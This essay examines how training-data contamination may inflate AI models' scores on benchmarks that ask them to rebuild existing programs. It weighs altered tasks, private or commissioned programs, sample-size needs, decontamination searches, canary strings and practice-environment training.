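Llama 4 Maverick, for example, solved 48.6% of the original BigCodeBench tasks but only about 29% of the altered ones. Greater difficulty doesn't seem to explain the drop. Four programmers judged 79% of the altered BigCodeBench tasks to be about as difficult as the originals, and judged the rest to be split almost evenly between harder and easier.

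Even so, memory probably explains only part of the drop. If models had been repeating the old solutions, their answers to the altered tasks should have closely resembled them, but Maverick's average similarity was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues multiply the similarity by the relative drop to get an index of harmful memorization, which is high only when both are high. Maverick's index was 0.09.

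The index can also rise without any memory of the tested tasks. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on other BigCodeBench tasks, its index on the held-out tasks rose from 0.07 to 0.18. They suggest that the model relied more on familiar solution patterns or adapted less well to changed requirements. They don't treat a high index as proof that a model had trained on the original task.

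### What a whole-program experiment would need

These tasks are single functions, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave whole repositories to future work. No published experiment appears to have altered the behavior of whole programs and measured how much worse models do at rebuilding them. Function-level results are a poor guide to what such an experiment would find, because a longer program gives the model more chances to fall back on a remembered detail, but an agent working for hours also has more chances to notice the mistake.

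To be convincing, the experiment would need the comparison that Bisharat and colleagues used, with similar changes made to famous programs and to programs of similar size and difficulty that the model couldn't have seen. Suppose a model's score falls from 60% to 40% on the famous programs and from 50% to 42% on the unseen ones. The extra 12-point drop on the famous programs is a reasonable estimate of how much the model had gained from memory that the changes made useless. The total benefit of memory could be larger, because the model can still use what it remembers about the unchanged parts.

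Designers could also test what a model already knows about a program by withholding the specification. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) asked four models questions about well-known Python projects, with and without access to the code. Access raised the average score by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper treats a high score without access as a sign of possible contamination. A similar test for rebuilding would give a model only the name "jq" and ask it to write the program. If the result passed most of the hidden tests, the model must have already known a great deal about jq. But that knowledge could have come from the manual as easily as from the source code, and the model might have rebuilt jq just as well from the specification alone.

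## Do programs the model cannot have seen settle the question?

A model can't recall a program that was never in its training data, so recall can't inflate its score on that program. If testers instead alter a famous program, the model can still use much of the old code. Testers can look for unseen programs in private code or among projects that appeared after the model's developer collected the training data. They can also pay engineers to write new ones.

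A private tool has no public source code, manual, bug reports or tutorials for a model to train on. If a model does worse on unseen programs like this than on comparable famous ones, the difference reflects all its training data about the famous ones, including documentation as well as source code.

### Private code

Only three of MirrorCode's 25 targets are private, and Epoch AI's leaderboard includes just two of them because it leaves out the small programs. Each model's 12 attempts at private targets therefore cover only two programs.

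Suppose a model rebuilds two of the three private programs. The 95% interval for its true success rate $p$ runs from the rate at which it would do at least this well only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which it would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.09 \qquad\qquad 1 - p^3 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.99$$

So the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Even if the model had succeeded on all three programs, its true rate could still be as low as 29%. Three programs are enough to show that a model sometimes succeeds without recall, but too few to show whether using public programs raises its score by 10 points.

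A private task can also be based on a public program. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) withheld 858 tasks based on 12 public repositories and created another 276 from 18 codebases that they bought from startups. Only the startup code was plausibly missing from the training data. Epoch AI doesn't specify on its website whether the source code of MirrorCode's three private targets was ever public.

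Models did far worse on the startup code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and 15.7% of the startup tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1%. If contamination explained the whole gap, it would account for most of each model's public score. Deng and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the difficulty of enterprise codebases. Difficulty probably explains much of the gap, but the two sets differ in too many ways to tell how much.

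Private code often differs from public code even in the same language. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports that bug descriptions averaged 94 words in its proprietary projects and 164 in its public benchmark. The proprietary fixes were also larger, adding 2.6 new files on average, while the public ones added hardly any. A model would probably do worse on such private tasks even if it had never seen any of the public code.

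Private code is also hard for outsiders to check. For legal reasons, Deng and colleagues can't release the startup tasks, so no one else can look for faulty tests in them. That is a serious drawback because OpenAI believes many of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

### What the model's developer receives

Most leading models run on servers that their developers control or supply, so testing a model on a private program can expose parts of the program to the company that will train the next model. Deng and colleagues analyzed only the public tasks in detail, to avoid leaking the startup tasks.

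*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 new programming tasks, 76 of them private. But the researchers ran all seven models through the providers' own interfaces, so the providers received the private task descriptions and whatever code the agents opened. This can't have affected the first results, because the models had already finished training. It could affect later models if a provider trains on that material, which depends on its agreement with the tester.

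Rebuilding benchmarks leak less than bug-fixing ones because the agent never reads the original source. Epoch AI also scores MirrorCode solutions in a separate sandbox, so the model never sees the hidden tests. The model's provider still receives the documentation, the visible tests, the original program's output and the model's own version of the program. If that version is nearly correct, the provider's record of the run contains a working answer. Scores from the first models to attempt a private program are therefore the most trustworthy, and testers should eventually replace the program. If a model's weights are downloadable, testers can avoid this leak by running the model on their own machines.

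### Programs published after training

Recent public programs are much cheaper to use than purchased code, but they stay unseen only until a developer trains a new model on them. Testers also need to know when a model's training data ends, and companies don't always publish that date.

Using a recent version of an old program doesn't rule out contamination. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, 82 of the 100 tasks start from code committed in August or September 2026. Vrdoljak and colleagues still warn that the models have probably trained on code from these repositories, because the projects are public.

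New repositories can contain old code too. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, test whether a model has trained on a repository by looking for words that recur in it but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. They show the model the code leading up to each word and count how often it produces the word exactly. If an unfamiliar repository gives a hit with probability $P_0$ on each of $n$ queries, the chance of at least $k$ hits is

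$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

For example, if $P_0$ is 0.1, five hits in 20 queries give $p \approx 0.04$. (The actual test gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.) Wu and colleagues flag a repository when $p$ is below 0.05.

Wu and colleagues applied the test to 580 repositories from RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark. All the repositories date from October to December 2023, a period the researchers say falls after the three models' reported training cutoffs, with minimal overlap.

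| Model | Repositories flagged | Share of 580 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 78 | 13.4% |
| DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite | 82 | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 11.7% |

Wu and colleagues round these shares to about 15%. A test with this threshold would flag about 5% of the repositories, or 29, by chance even if the models had seen none of the code. The excess is therefore 39 to 53 repositories, or 7–9% of the total. This estimate is rough because queries from the same repository aren't fully independent, which can raise the false-alarm rate above 5%.

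Code reuse is the most likely reason for the excess. Programmers often start a project from a template, paste in parts of an older one, or upload an existing project under a new account. The test flagged all three models on xuechengzaixian, a repository of several Java teaching projects. A project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

Wu and colleagues found the same problem when they tested BenchChecker on models with known training data. They attribute 90.3% of its false alarms on repositories from after the training cutoff to reused code. One such repository used an existing template for business applications, and a model correctly completed rare names from the template, such as `AuthorizationScope`.

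A flagged repository may still consist mostly of new code, so these results don't mean 7–9% of recent programs are useless as held-out targets. Wu and colleagues also report that models exactly completed up to 60% more lines in the flagged repositories than in those that appeared unseen. That comparison is partly circular, because BenchChecker flags a repository when the model is good at completing its code exactly.

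Benchmark designers could reduce the problem by searching older public code for long matching passages before they accept a new program. This wouldn't catch a program that copies an old one's logic in a different language. Recent programs may also be partly AI-written, and a model might easily reproduce code written by a closely related model without having seen it.

A program's age can also affect how hard it is to rebuild. ProgramBench's median target is almost eight years old, while a program released last month usually has less documentation and fewer tests. The newer program may be easier to rebuild because it does less, or harder because it is poorly documented.

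### Programs written for the test

Commissioning original tasks gives benchmark designers the most control. DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark from the company Datacurve, contains 113 original tasks in 91 active open-source repositories. Epoch AI says the task writers start from scratch and never submit their changes to the projects, so no public solution should exist. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) likewise describes software engineers writing both the tasks and the programs that check the answers.

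Each DeepSWE task is a change to an existing public program. A model can't have memorized the change unless someone leaked it, but it may have learned the surrounding code very well in training.

ExpertCrowd-SWE uses a similar approach and gives some idea of the work involved. Thirty-nine engineers contributed tasks, but the final 100 came from 17 of them. A reviewer had to approve each draft before the engineer could build the task, and a senior engineer checked the finished version. The engineers couldn't use AI for the idea or the reference solution. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, whereas the median ProgramBench target has about 18 times as many lines.

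No clone-from-spec benchmark appears to use newly commissioned target programs on any scale. Ding and colleagues had engineers write new specifications and tests for E2E-SWE, but took all 186 programs from public repositories. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) comes closer. Agents build command-line tools from written specifications, with hidden tests, and then extend them in stages. But one task is a code-search tool "inspired by ast-grep", an existing open-source program.

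A commissioned program's resemblance to older ones isn't a serious flaw, because almost any useful new program resembles an older one, and general knowledge that helps with a new program should count as skill. A bigger worry is that commissioned programs may be too tidy. Part of the difficulty of rebuilding jq comes from odd behavior that built up over years of use, and an engineer writing a new program in a few weeks might not produce much of it.

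Benchmark designers could save money by having AI write the programs. But these programs might favor models from the same family as the one that wrote them, so using several families and having people check the results would be safer.

### Matching seen and unseen programs

A model's score on unseen programs measures how well it rebuilds those programs. It doesn't reveal how much contamination inflated the score on public ones. For that, testers need seen and unseen programs of similar size, from similar domains, with equally good documentation and equally strict tests. If the two groups differ in difficulty, the gap between the scores combines two effects:

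$$\text{score on seen} - \text{score on unseen} = \text{inflation} + \text{difference in difficulty}$$

Test strictness alone could create a huge gap, as the earlier comparison between E2E-SWE's 38 tests and ProgramBench's 770 showed.

In BenchChecker, Wu and colleagues removed SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fixes were still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, since the model had probably trained on them. A system using the Doubao-Seed model solved 78.8% of all 500 tasks but only 74.7% of the 174 that remained.

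However, 14% of the remaining tasks had a difficulty rating of one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. Reweighting the 174 tasks to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty ratings gives a score of 77.6%, which reduces the gap from 4.1 points to 1.2. The same adjustment reduces the gap for one of the GPT-5 systems from 7.4 points to 4.1. The ratings are coarse, so some of the remaining gap may also reflect difficulty.

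Testing several models on both groups would help detect a poor match. If the unseen programs are harder, even models that recall little should do worse on them. Suppose Claude Opus 5, which copied heavily on some E2E-SWE tasks, scores 12 points lower on the unseen group, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied little, scores 4 points lower. The 8-point difference between these drops would be hard to explain by difficulty. It might understate how much recall inflated Opus 5's score on the public programs, because Sol could also have benefited from remembering how those programs work.

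### How many programs would it take?

Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% on seen programs and 50% on unseen ones. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With one attempt per program and independent samples, the number of programs needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

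where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. For 60% and 50%, this gives roughly 390.

| Success rate on seen programs | Success rate on unseen programs | Programs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | About 40 |
| 60% | 40% | About 100 |
| 60% | 50% | About 390 |
| 60% | 55% | About 1,530 |

ProgramBench, by Yang and colleagues, uses 200 existing public programs. Comparing them with 200 perfectly matched unseen programs would detect a real 10-point difference only about half the time. Adding more public programs would help, but even with an unlimited supply, about 200 unseen ones would still be needed to detect the difference reliably.

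A larger sample also can't correct a bad match. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that, in evaluations generally, more samples can't repair a set of tasks that leaves out the work people actually do.

Even 390 programs per group may be too few to detect the real effect. The simple comparison on E2E-SWE estimated it at about 1 point for Opus 5, and probably no more than 4. An experiment of this size could still test the harsher assumption behind the 10-point estimate, that recall explained every success on a heavily copied task.

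Testing two groups of 390 programs would take 780 runs per model, which would cost about $200,000 at the $251 that Claude Opus 4.7 needed for gotree. A single 19-day run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and at that price the 780 runs would cost about $2 million. Writing the unseen programs could cost far more. If each one took as long to write as Epoch AI thinks a human would need to rebuild gotree, one engineer would need between 15 and 130 years to write all 390, though smaller programs or help from AI would reduce that a lot.

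Running each program several times helps less than one might hope, because success depends heavily on which program the model gets. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variation in results comes from differences between programs, $m$ runs per program multiply the required number of programs by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

The figures Vrdoljak and colleagues report imply that $\rho$ is about three quarters for Claude Opus 5.5 and over nine tenths for GPT-6 Astra. With $\rho = 0.75$, four runs per program would reduce the requirement from 390 to about 320, and more runs could not bring it below about 290. Their scores allow partial credit, so the exact fractions may not apply to a benchmark that counts only full passes.

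Testers could also use models whose training data ends at different times. Suppose an older model's data ends in January and a newer one's in June. A program published in March is unseen for the older model but may be familiar to the newer one. A program published in August is unseen for both. Comparing the newer model's advantage on the two kinds of program gives

$$\text{inflation} \approx (\text{new} - \text{old})_{\text{March programs}} - (\text{new} - \text{old})_{\text{August programs}}$$

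If the older model scores 40% on both groups and the newer one scores 58% on the March programs and 52% on the August ones, the estimated inflation is 6 points. The two groups no longer have to be equally difficult, as long as the newer model would beat the older one by the same margin on both without contamination.

This design doesn't necessarily need fewer programs than the simple comparison, because combining four scores adds noise. It needs fewer only if the two models' results on the same programs have a correlation above 0.5. For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the correlation was 0.42, though results from two versions of the same model would probably be more strongly correlated.

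It would also provide little evidence about the most famous targets. A program published three months before a model's cutoff has had little time to spread through forks, ports and tutorials, so the model has probably memorized much less of it than of jq or SQLite.

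## Can the original programs be kept out of the training data?

Benchmark designers can avoid contamination by choosing programs that no model has seen. An AI developer could get a similar result with famous programs through one form of decontamination, which is to search the training data for those programs before training starts and delete the documents that match.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic deleted documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer evaluations, it compared every 20-token sequence in its training documents with the evaluation text and dropped documents with more than 40% overlap. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand. Some material still got through, including answers written by other models and rephrased questions from AIME, a math competition. On one AIME question, Opus 4.5 worked out a fraction whose numerator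 and denominator add up to 60,671 but gave the correct answer, 237, which it had probably memorized.

The choice of which files to remove from the training data matters most for a clone-from-spec benchmark, because the benchmark's own files are mainly instructions and tests, while the answers are in the target programs' repositories. A developer could delete every copy of ProgramBench's files, truthfully say that it had decontaminated its data, and still train on all of jq's source code.

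Testers can also remove affected tasks from the benchmark. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) does both, deleting overlapping training text and rescoring models without the test questions that share a 13-word sequence with the training data. Removing tasks works when few of them overlap, but it would leave hardly anything of ProgramBench, because all its targets are public.

### What would a search for jq miss?

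A developer that wanted to remove jq's source code from its training data could search by repository name, by file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file changes), or by overlapping token sequences.

| Material in the training data | Repository name | File hash | 20-token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork with a few edited lines | Found if the fork keeps the name | Finds only the unedited files | Found |
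| Copy inside another project | Missed | Found if unedited | Depends on how the developer divides documents |
| Copy with new names for the project and its variables | Missed | Missed | Often missed |
| gojq, the version in Go | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Tutorial that explains part of the code | Missed | Missed | Usually missed |
| Language model's rewrite of jq | Missed | Missed | Usually missed |

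The developer could search for any name containing "jq", which would find gojq but also projects that merely use jq. Scattered edits reduce overlap as well as containment. If a fraction $q$ of the tokens changes at random, about $(1-q)^{20}$ of the 20-token sequences remain unchanged, so a test with a 40% cutoff misses the copy once $q$ exceeds 4.5%. A copy of jq inside a large project can also be missed if the developer joins the project's files into one document, because jq then makes up only a small share of it.

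*AgentSeal*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, found that some of the benchmark's repositories had many copies in forks, mirrors, course projects and generated datasets, while others appeared to have far fewer. A developer that removed only the official repositories from its training data would therefore protect some tasks much better than others.

Comparing meaning instead of text would catch more matches. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) adds a semantic check to its text searches, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. Those five million or so pairs are manageable, but a pretraining dataset is far larger. At that scale, even a low false alarm rate would remove a lot of code. The best language-model judge that Meeus and colleagues tested recognized 68% of functions that behaved alike, with a 1% false alarm rate. At those rates, a developer comparing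 all its training code with even a single jq function would wrongly delete about 1% of the code and still miss about a third of the real matches.

### How much survives deletion?

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* used ordinary web text to test whether deleting passages from the training data stops a model from completing them. The researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens whose second half the model could complete exactly from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

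Some of the passages still had near-duplicates or shorter fragments in the data. Others followed predictable patterns, such as counting, so the 40% reflects some prediction as well as memory. When the researchers deleted all text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

A five-token filter would remove too much source code. The start of an ordinary C loop, `for (i = 0`, is about five tokens long, so a developer that deleted everything sharing a sequence that short with jq would lose a large part of the world's C code.

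### Canary strings

Benchmark designers can make their files easier to find by adding a canary string, a sequence of characters that occurs nowhere else. Developers can then drop every document that contains it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes a second use. If a model can reproduce the string, it probably trained on a document containing it. Every task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes a canary string.

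Canary strings work only if developers filter out the documents that contain them. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string. Google instead filters out the text of benchmark questions. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this as the stronger method because it also works on copies without the string. Developers could easily use both methods.

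Opus 4.5 is more puzzling because Anthropic says it did filter for canary strings. The model may have learned the string from a document whose formatting hid it from the filter. Blog posts about AI evaluations also contain the string, so a model that can reproduce it wasn't necessarily trained on any of the tasks.

A canary string can also help detect leaks of private tasks. *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same string in its public repository and on every private item. If a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the repository, the private items have probably leaked. But outsiders rarely know what a developer had access to, so a separate string for the private items would give clearer evidence.

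Canary strings could protect ProgramBench's tests, the specifications that Ding and colleagues commissioned for E2E-SWE, and records of models working on the tasks, which may contain nearly complete solutions. They can't protect jq, because even if its maintainers added a string today, the copies people have made over the years wouldn't have it, and neither would most ports and tutorials. The maintainers also have little reason to ask AI developers to ignore their program.

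### Why would a developer keep the programs?

Many people ask AI models for help with the software that these benchmarks use, such as writing jq filters, converting video with FFmpeg or finding out why a SQLite query is slow. An AI developer could remove the source code from the training data and keep the manuals, but the source sometimes explains behavior that the manuals don't. It is also useful to programmers who maintain these projects or build on them.

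Timing is also a problem, because developers could not have known to remove ProgramBench's target programs from the data of models trained before the benchmark came out. To keep up with new benchmarks, a developer would have to remove additional popular software each time it trained a model.

Outsiders can't check what a developer removed. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 passed 84–93% of ProgramBench's hidden tests, depending on how many episodes of work it had. This is a different measure from the resolve rate, and it excludes 34 tasks on which the original program itself scored below 90%. In its account of the result, Anthropic doesn't mention removing the target programs from the training data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the model's training data as undisclosed.

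Publishing the training data helps, but *Gaperon* (2025) points out that outsiders would still struggle to verify that a developer trained the model on that data, because repeating the training is so expensive. For closed models, outsiders have to trust the developer.

### Training with and without the programs

A developer can measure score inflation directly if it is willing to pay to train a second model without the target programs. The developer should replace the deleted code with other code so that both models train on the same amount of code.

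A more informative version would use the design of Singh's *LeakScale* experiment. The developer splits the targets into groups A and B, deletes B from the first model's data and A from the second's, and calculates

$$\text{inflation} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{first} - \text{second})_A + (\text{second} - \text{first})_B\big]$$

If the first model scores 58% on A and 50% on B, while the second scores 52% on A and 54% on B, the estimate is 5 points. Each model was trained on one group, so a general advantage for either model cancels out. The two groups don't have to be equally difficult, because the two models are always compared on the same programs.

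If the filter missed forks and ports of jq, the model trained without jq would still learn part of it, and the estimate of contamination's effect would be too low. Using much smaller models would save money, but they can't rebuild programs well enough for the result to mean much.

Adding programs to the training data would take less compute than removing them. Researchers could take a capable open model and a set of programs it hasn't seen, then continue training one copy on the source code of half the programs and another copy on the other half. This would measure the effect of exposure late in training, which may differ from the effect of years of forks and tutorials scattered through pretraining. No published study appears to have done either experiment for whole programs.

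### The closest experiments so far

Several studies have contaminated models on purpose, mostly with short questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, the contaminated model averaged 53.3% on the six benchmarks it had trained on, while a version fine-tuned on a similar amount of clean data averaged 42.5%. The 10.8-point gap measures inflation fairly directly, but training on the exact questions and answers is much more direct exposure than training on a huge collection of web text that includes jq's code.

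In a more extreme case, Schaeffer and colleagues trained tiny models on copies of a math test. The most contaminated models got nearly full marks on it, but on problems with new wording or new numbers, models at every reported level of contamination scored 0.04% or less. These models could hardly do math at all, so nearly their whole score on the original test came from contamination. That makes them a poor guide to models that can already write large programs.

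*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated a measure of contamination on 74 models, some known to be contaminated and others known to be clean. When the researchers applied the measure to 47 public models, they found that contamination mostly raised scores by similar amounts and rarely changed the rankings. It could easily affect rankings more on benchmarks that ask models to rebuild programs, because some models copied far more than others on E2E-SWE.

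The effect of contamination can fade as training continues. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, all of it fresh. The extra text worsened heavily contaminated models' predictions on the math test. This happened when models with 34 million parameters had seen at least about 32 copies of the test, and when models with 93 million had seen at least one. Fine-tuning on similar problems also worsened the predictions of models that had seen more than 10 copies, apparently because they forgot memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve such problems.

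This is less reassuring for jq, because the experiments kept the number of copies fixed while the amount of other text grew. A developer who collects more of the web also collects more copies of jq.

### Practicing the test without seeing the answers

A developer could remove every target program from the training data and still train a model on hundreds of tasks in the same format. *MindForge*, a paper published in July 2026, describes turning 562 open-source programs into environments like ProgramBench's. The researchers had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, work in these environments, then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on 973 records of GLM-5.2's work. The share of ProgramBench tests that Qwen passed rose from 38.0% to 49.5%.

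The researchers also checked for repositories shared with seven other benchmarks. They found five, which affected 17 test items, and concluded that the overlap didn't imply any leak of tasks or solutions. They argue that the other benchmarks ask for changes to existing code, that the training never used their prompts, tests or reference solutions, and that the versions of the code differ. Their argument is mostly convincing, and 17 items are too few to explain the overall gains.

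But hiding the source from the agent doesn't fully keep it out of the training data, because the records contain code that GLM-5.2 wrote for the practice programs. GLM-5.2 may well have trained on the original source, and any code it reproduced from memory would have gone into Qwen's training data.

*MindForge* says that none of its practice programs are in ProgramBench, yet its list of shared repositories includes jq, which Anthropic names as a ProgramBench target. This conflict is unexplained, but one program can change an average over 200 tasks by at most half a point, so jq can't account for the 11.5-point gain.

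### Is the gain skill or familiarity?

Training a model to rebuild other programs doesn't expose it to the benchmark's answers, so it isn't contamination in the usual sense. It can still make the model's score misleading when compared with the scores of models that haven't had this training.

*How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained models on the same tasks in four output formats and found that a skill learned in one format often didn't show up in the others. The *MindForge* model, however, improved on all seven of the other benchmarks, including gains of 5.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 31 points on a test of translating C programs into Rust. So it learned more than how to do well on ProgramBench. But the MindForge researchers used the same agent software, mini-swe-agent, for the training records and every evaluation, so some of the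 improvement may come from familiarity with that software.

The improvement was also uneven. Training closed 86% of Qwen's 13.4-point gap with Claude Opus 4.7 on ProgramBench, but only about 31% of a 19-point gap on SWE-bench Pro. The 31% is rough because it relies on the score Anthropic announced for Opus 4.7, which probably came from different agent software. Still, the near tie on ProgramBench overstates how close Qwen is to Opus 4.7 at software engineering in general.

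Much of what Qwen learned seems to be persistence. It used 5.7 times as many tokens on ProgramBench as before and explored more of each original program. The researchers had kept any record that ended in a program that compiled, without testing whether the program behaved correctly. This also suggests that Qwen learned a way of working more than correct solutions.

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for this in *ProgramGym*. They built 1,648 practice environments, leaving out repositories used by existing coding benchmarks, and trained a newer Qwen model. They also wrote a workflow that makes a model study the original program, write its own version, and compare the two in separate sessions.

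| Qwen3.8-27B | Ordinary agent | With the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.9% | 55.7% |
| After training | 42.8% | 56.3% |

Training added 8.0 points with the ordinary agent but only 0.5 with the workflow. The untrained model could evidently write much better programs than its original score suggested and mainly needed a better procedure. Training probably taught it part of that procedure. It may also have taught some programming skill that didn't show up with the workflow, perhaps because the trained model had learned a different way of working.

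Knowing to explore a program thoroughly before rewriting it is a real skill that would also help with private programs. It is much less useful for jobs with no original to examine.

Researchers could further separate the two explanations with two checks from *How2Everything* (2026), which studies how models write step-by-step instructions. First, they could give the same training to weaker and stronger versions of a model, which should improve about equally if they are only learning the format. Second, they could limit the topics covered in training. If a model trained only on text-processing tools improved just as much on games and media software, it probably learned the format or a general way of working. If it improved mainly on text tools, it more likely learned how to build that kind of program.
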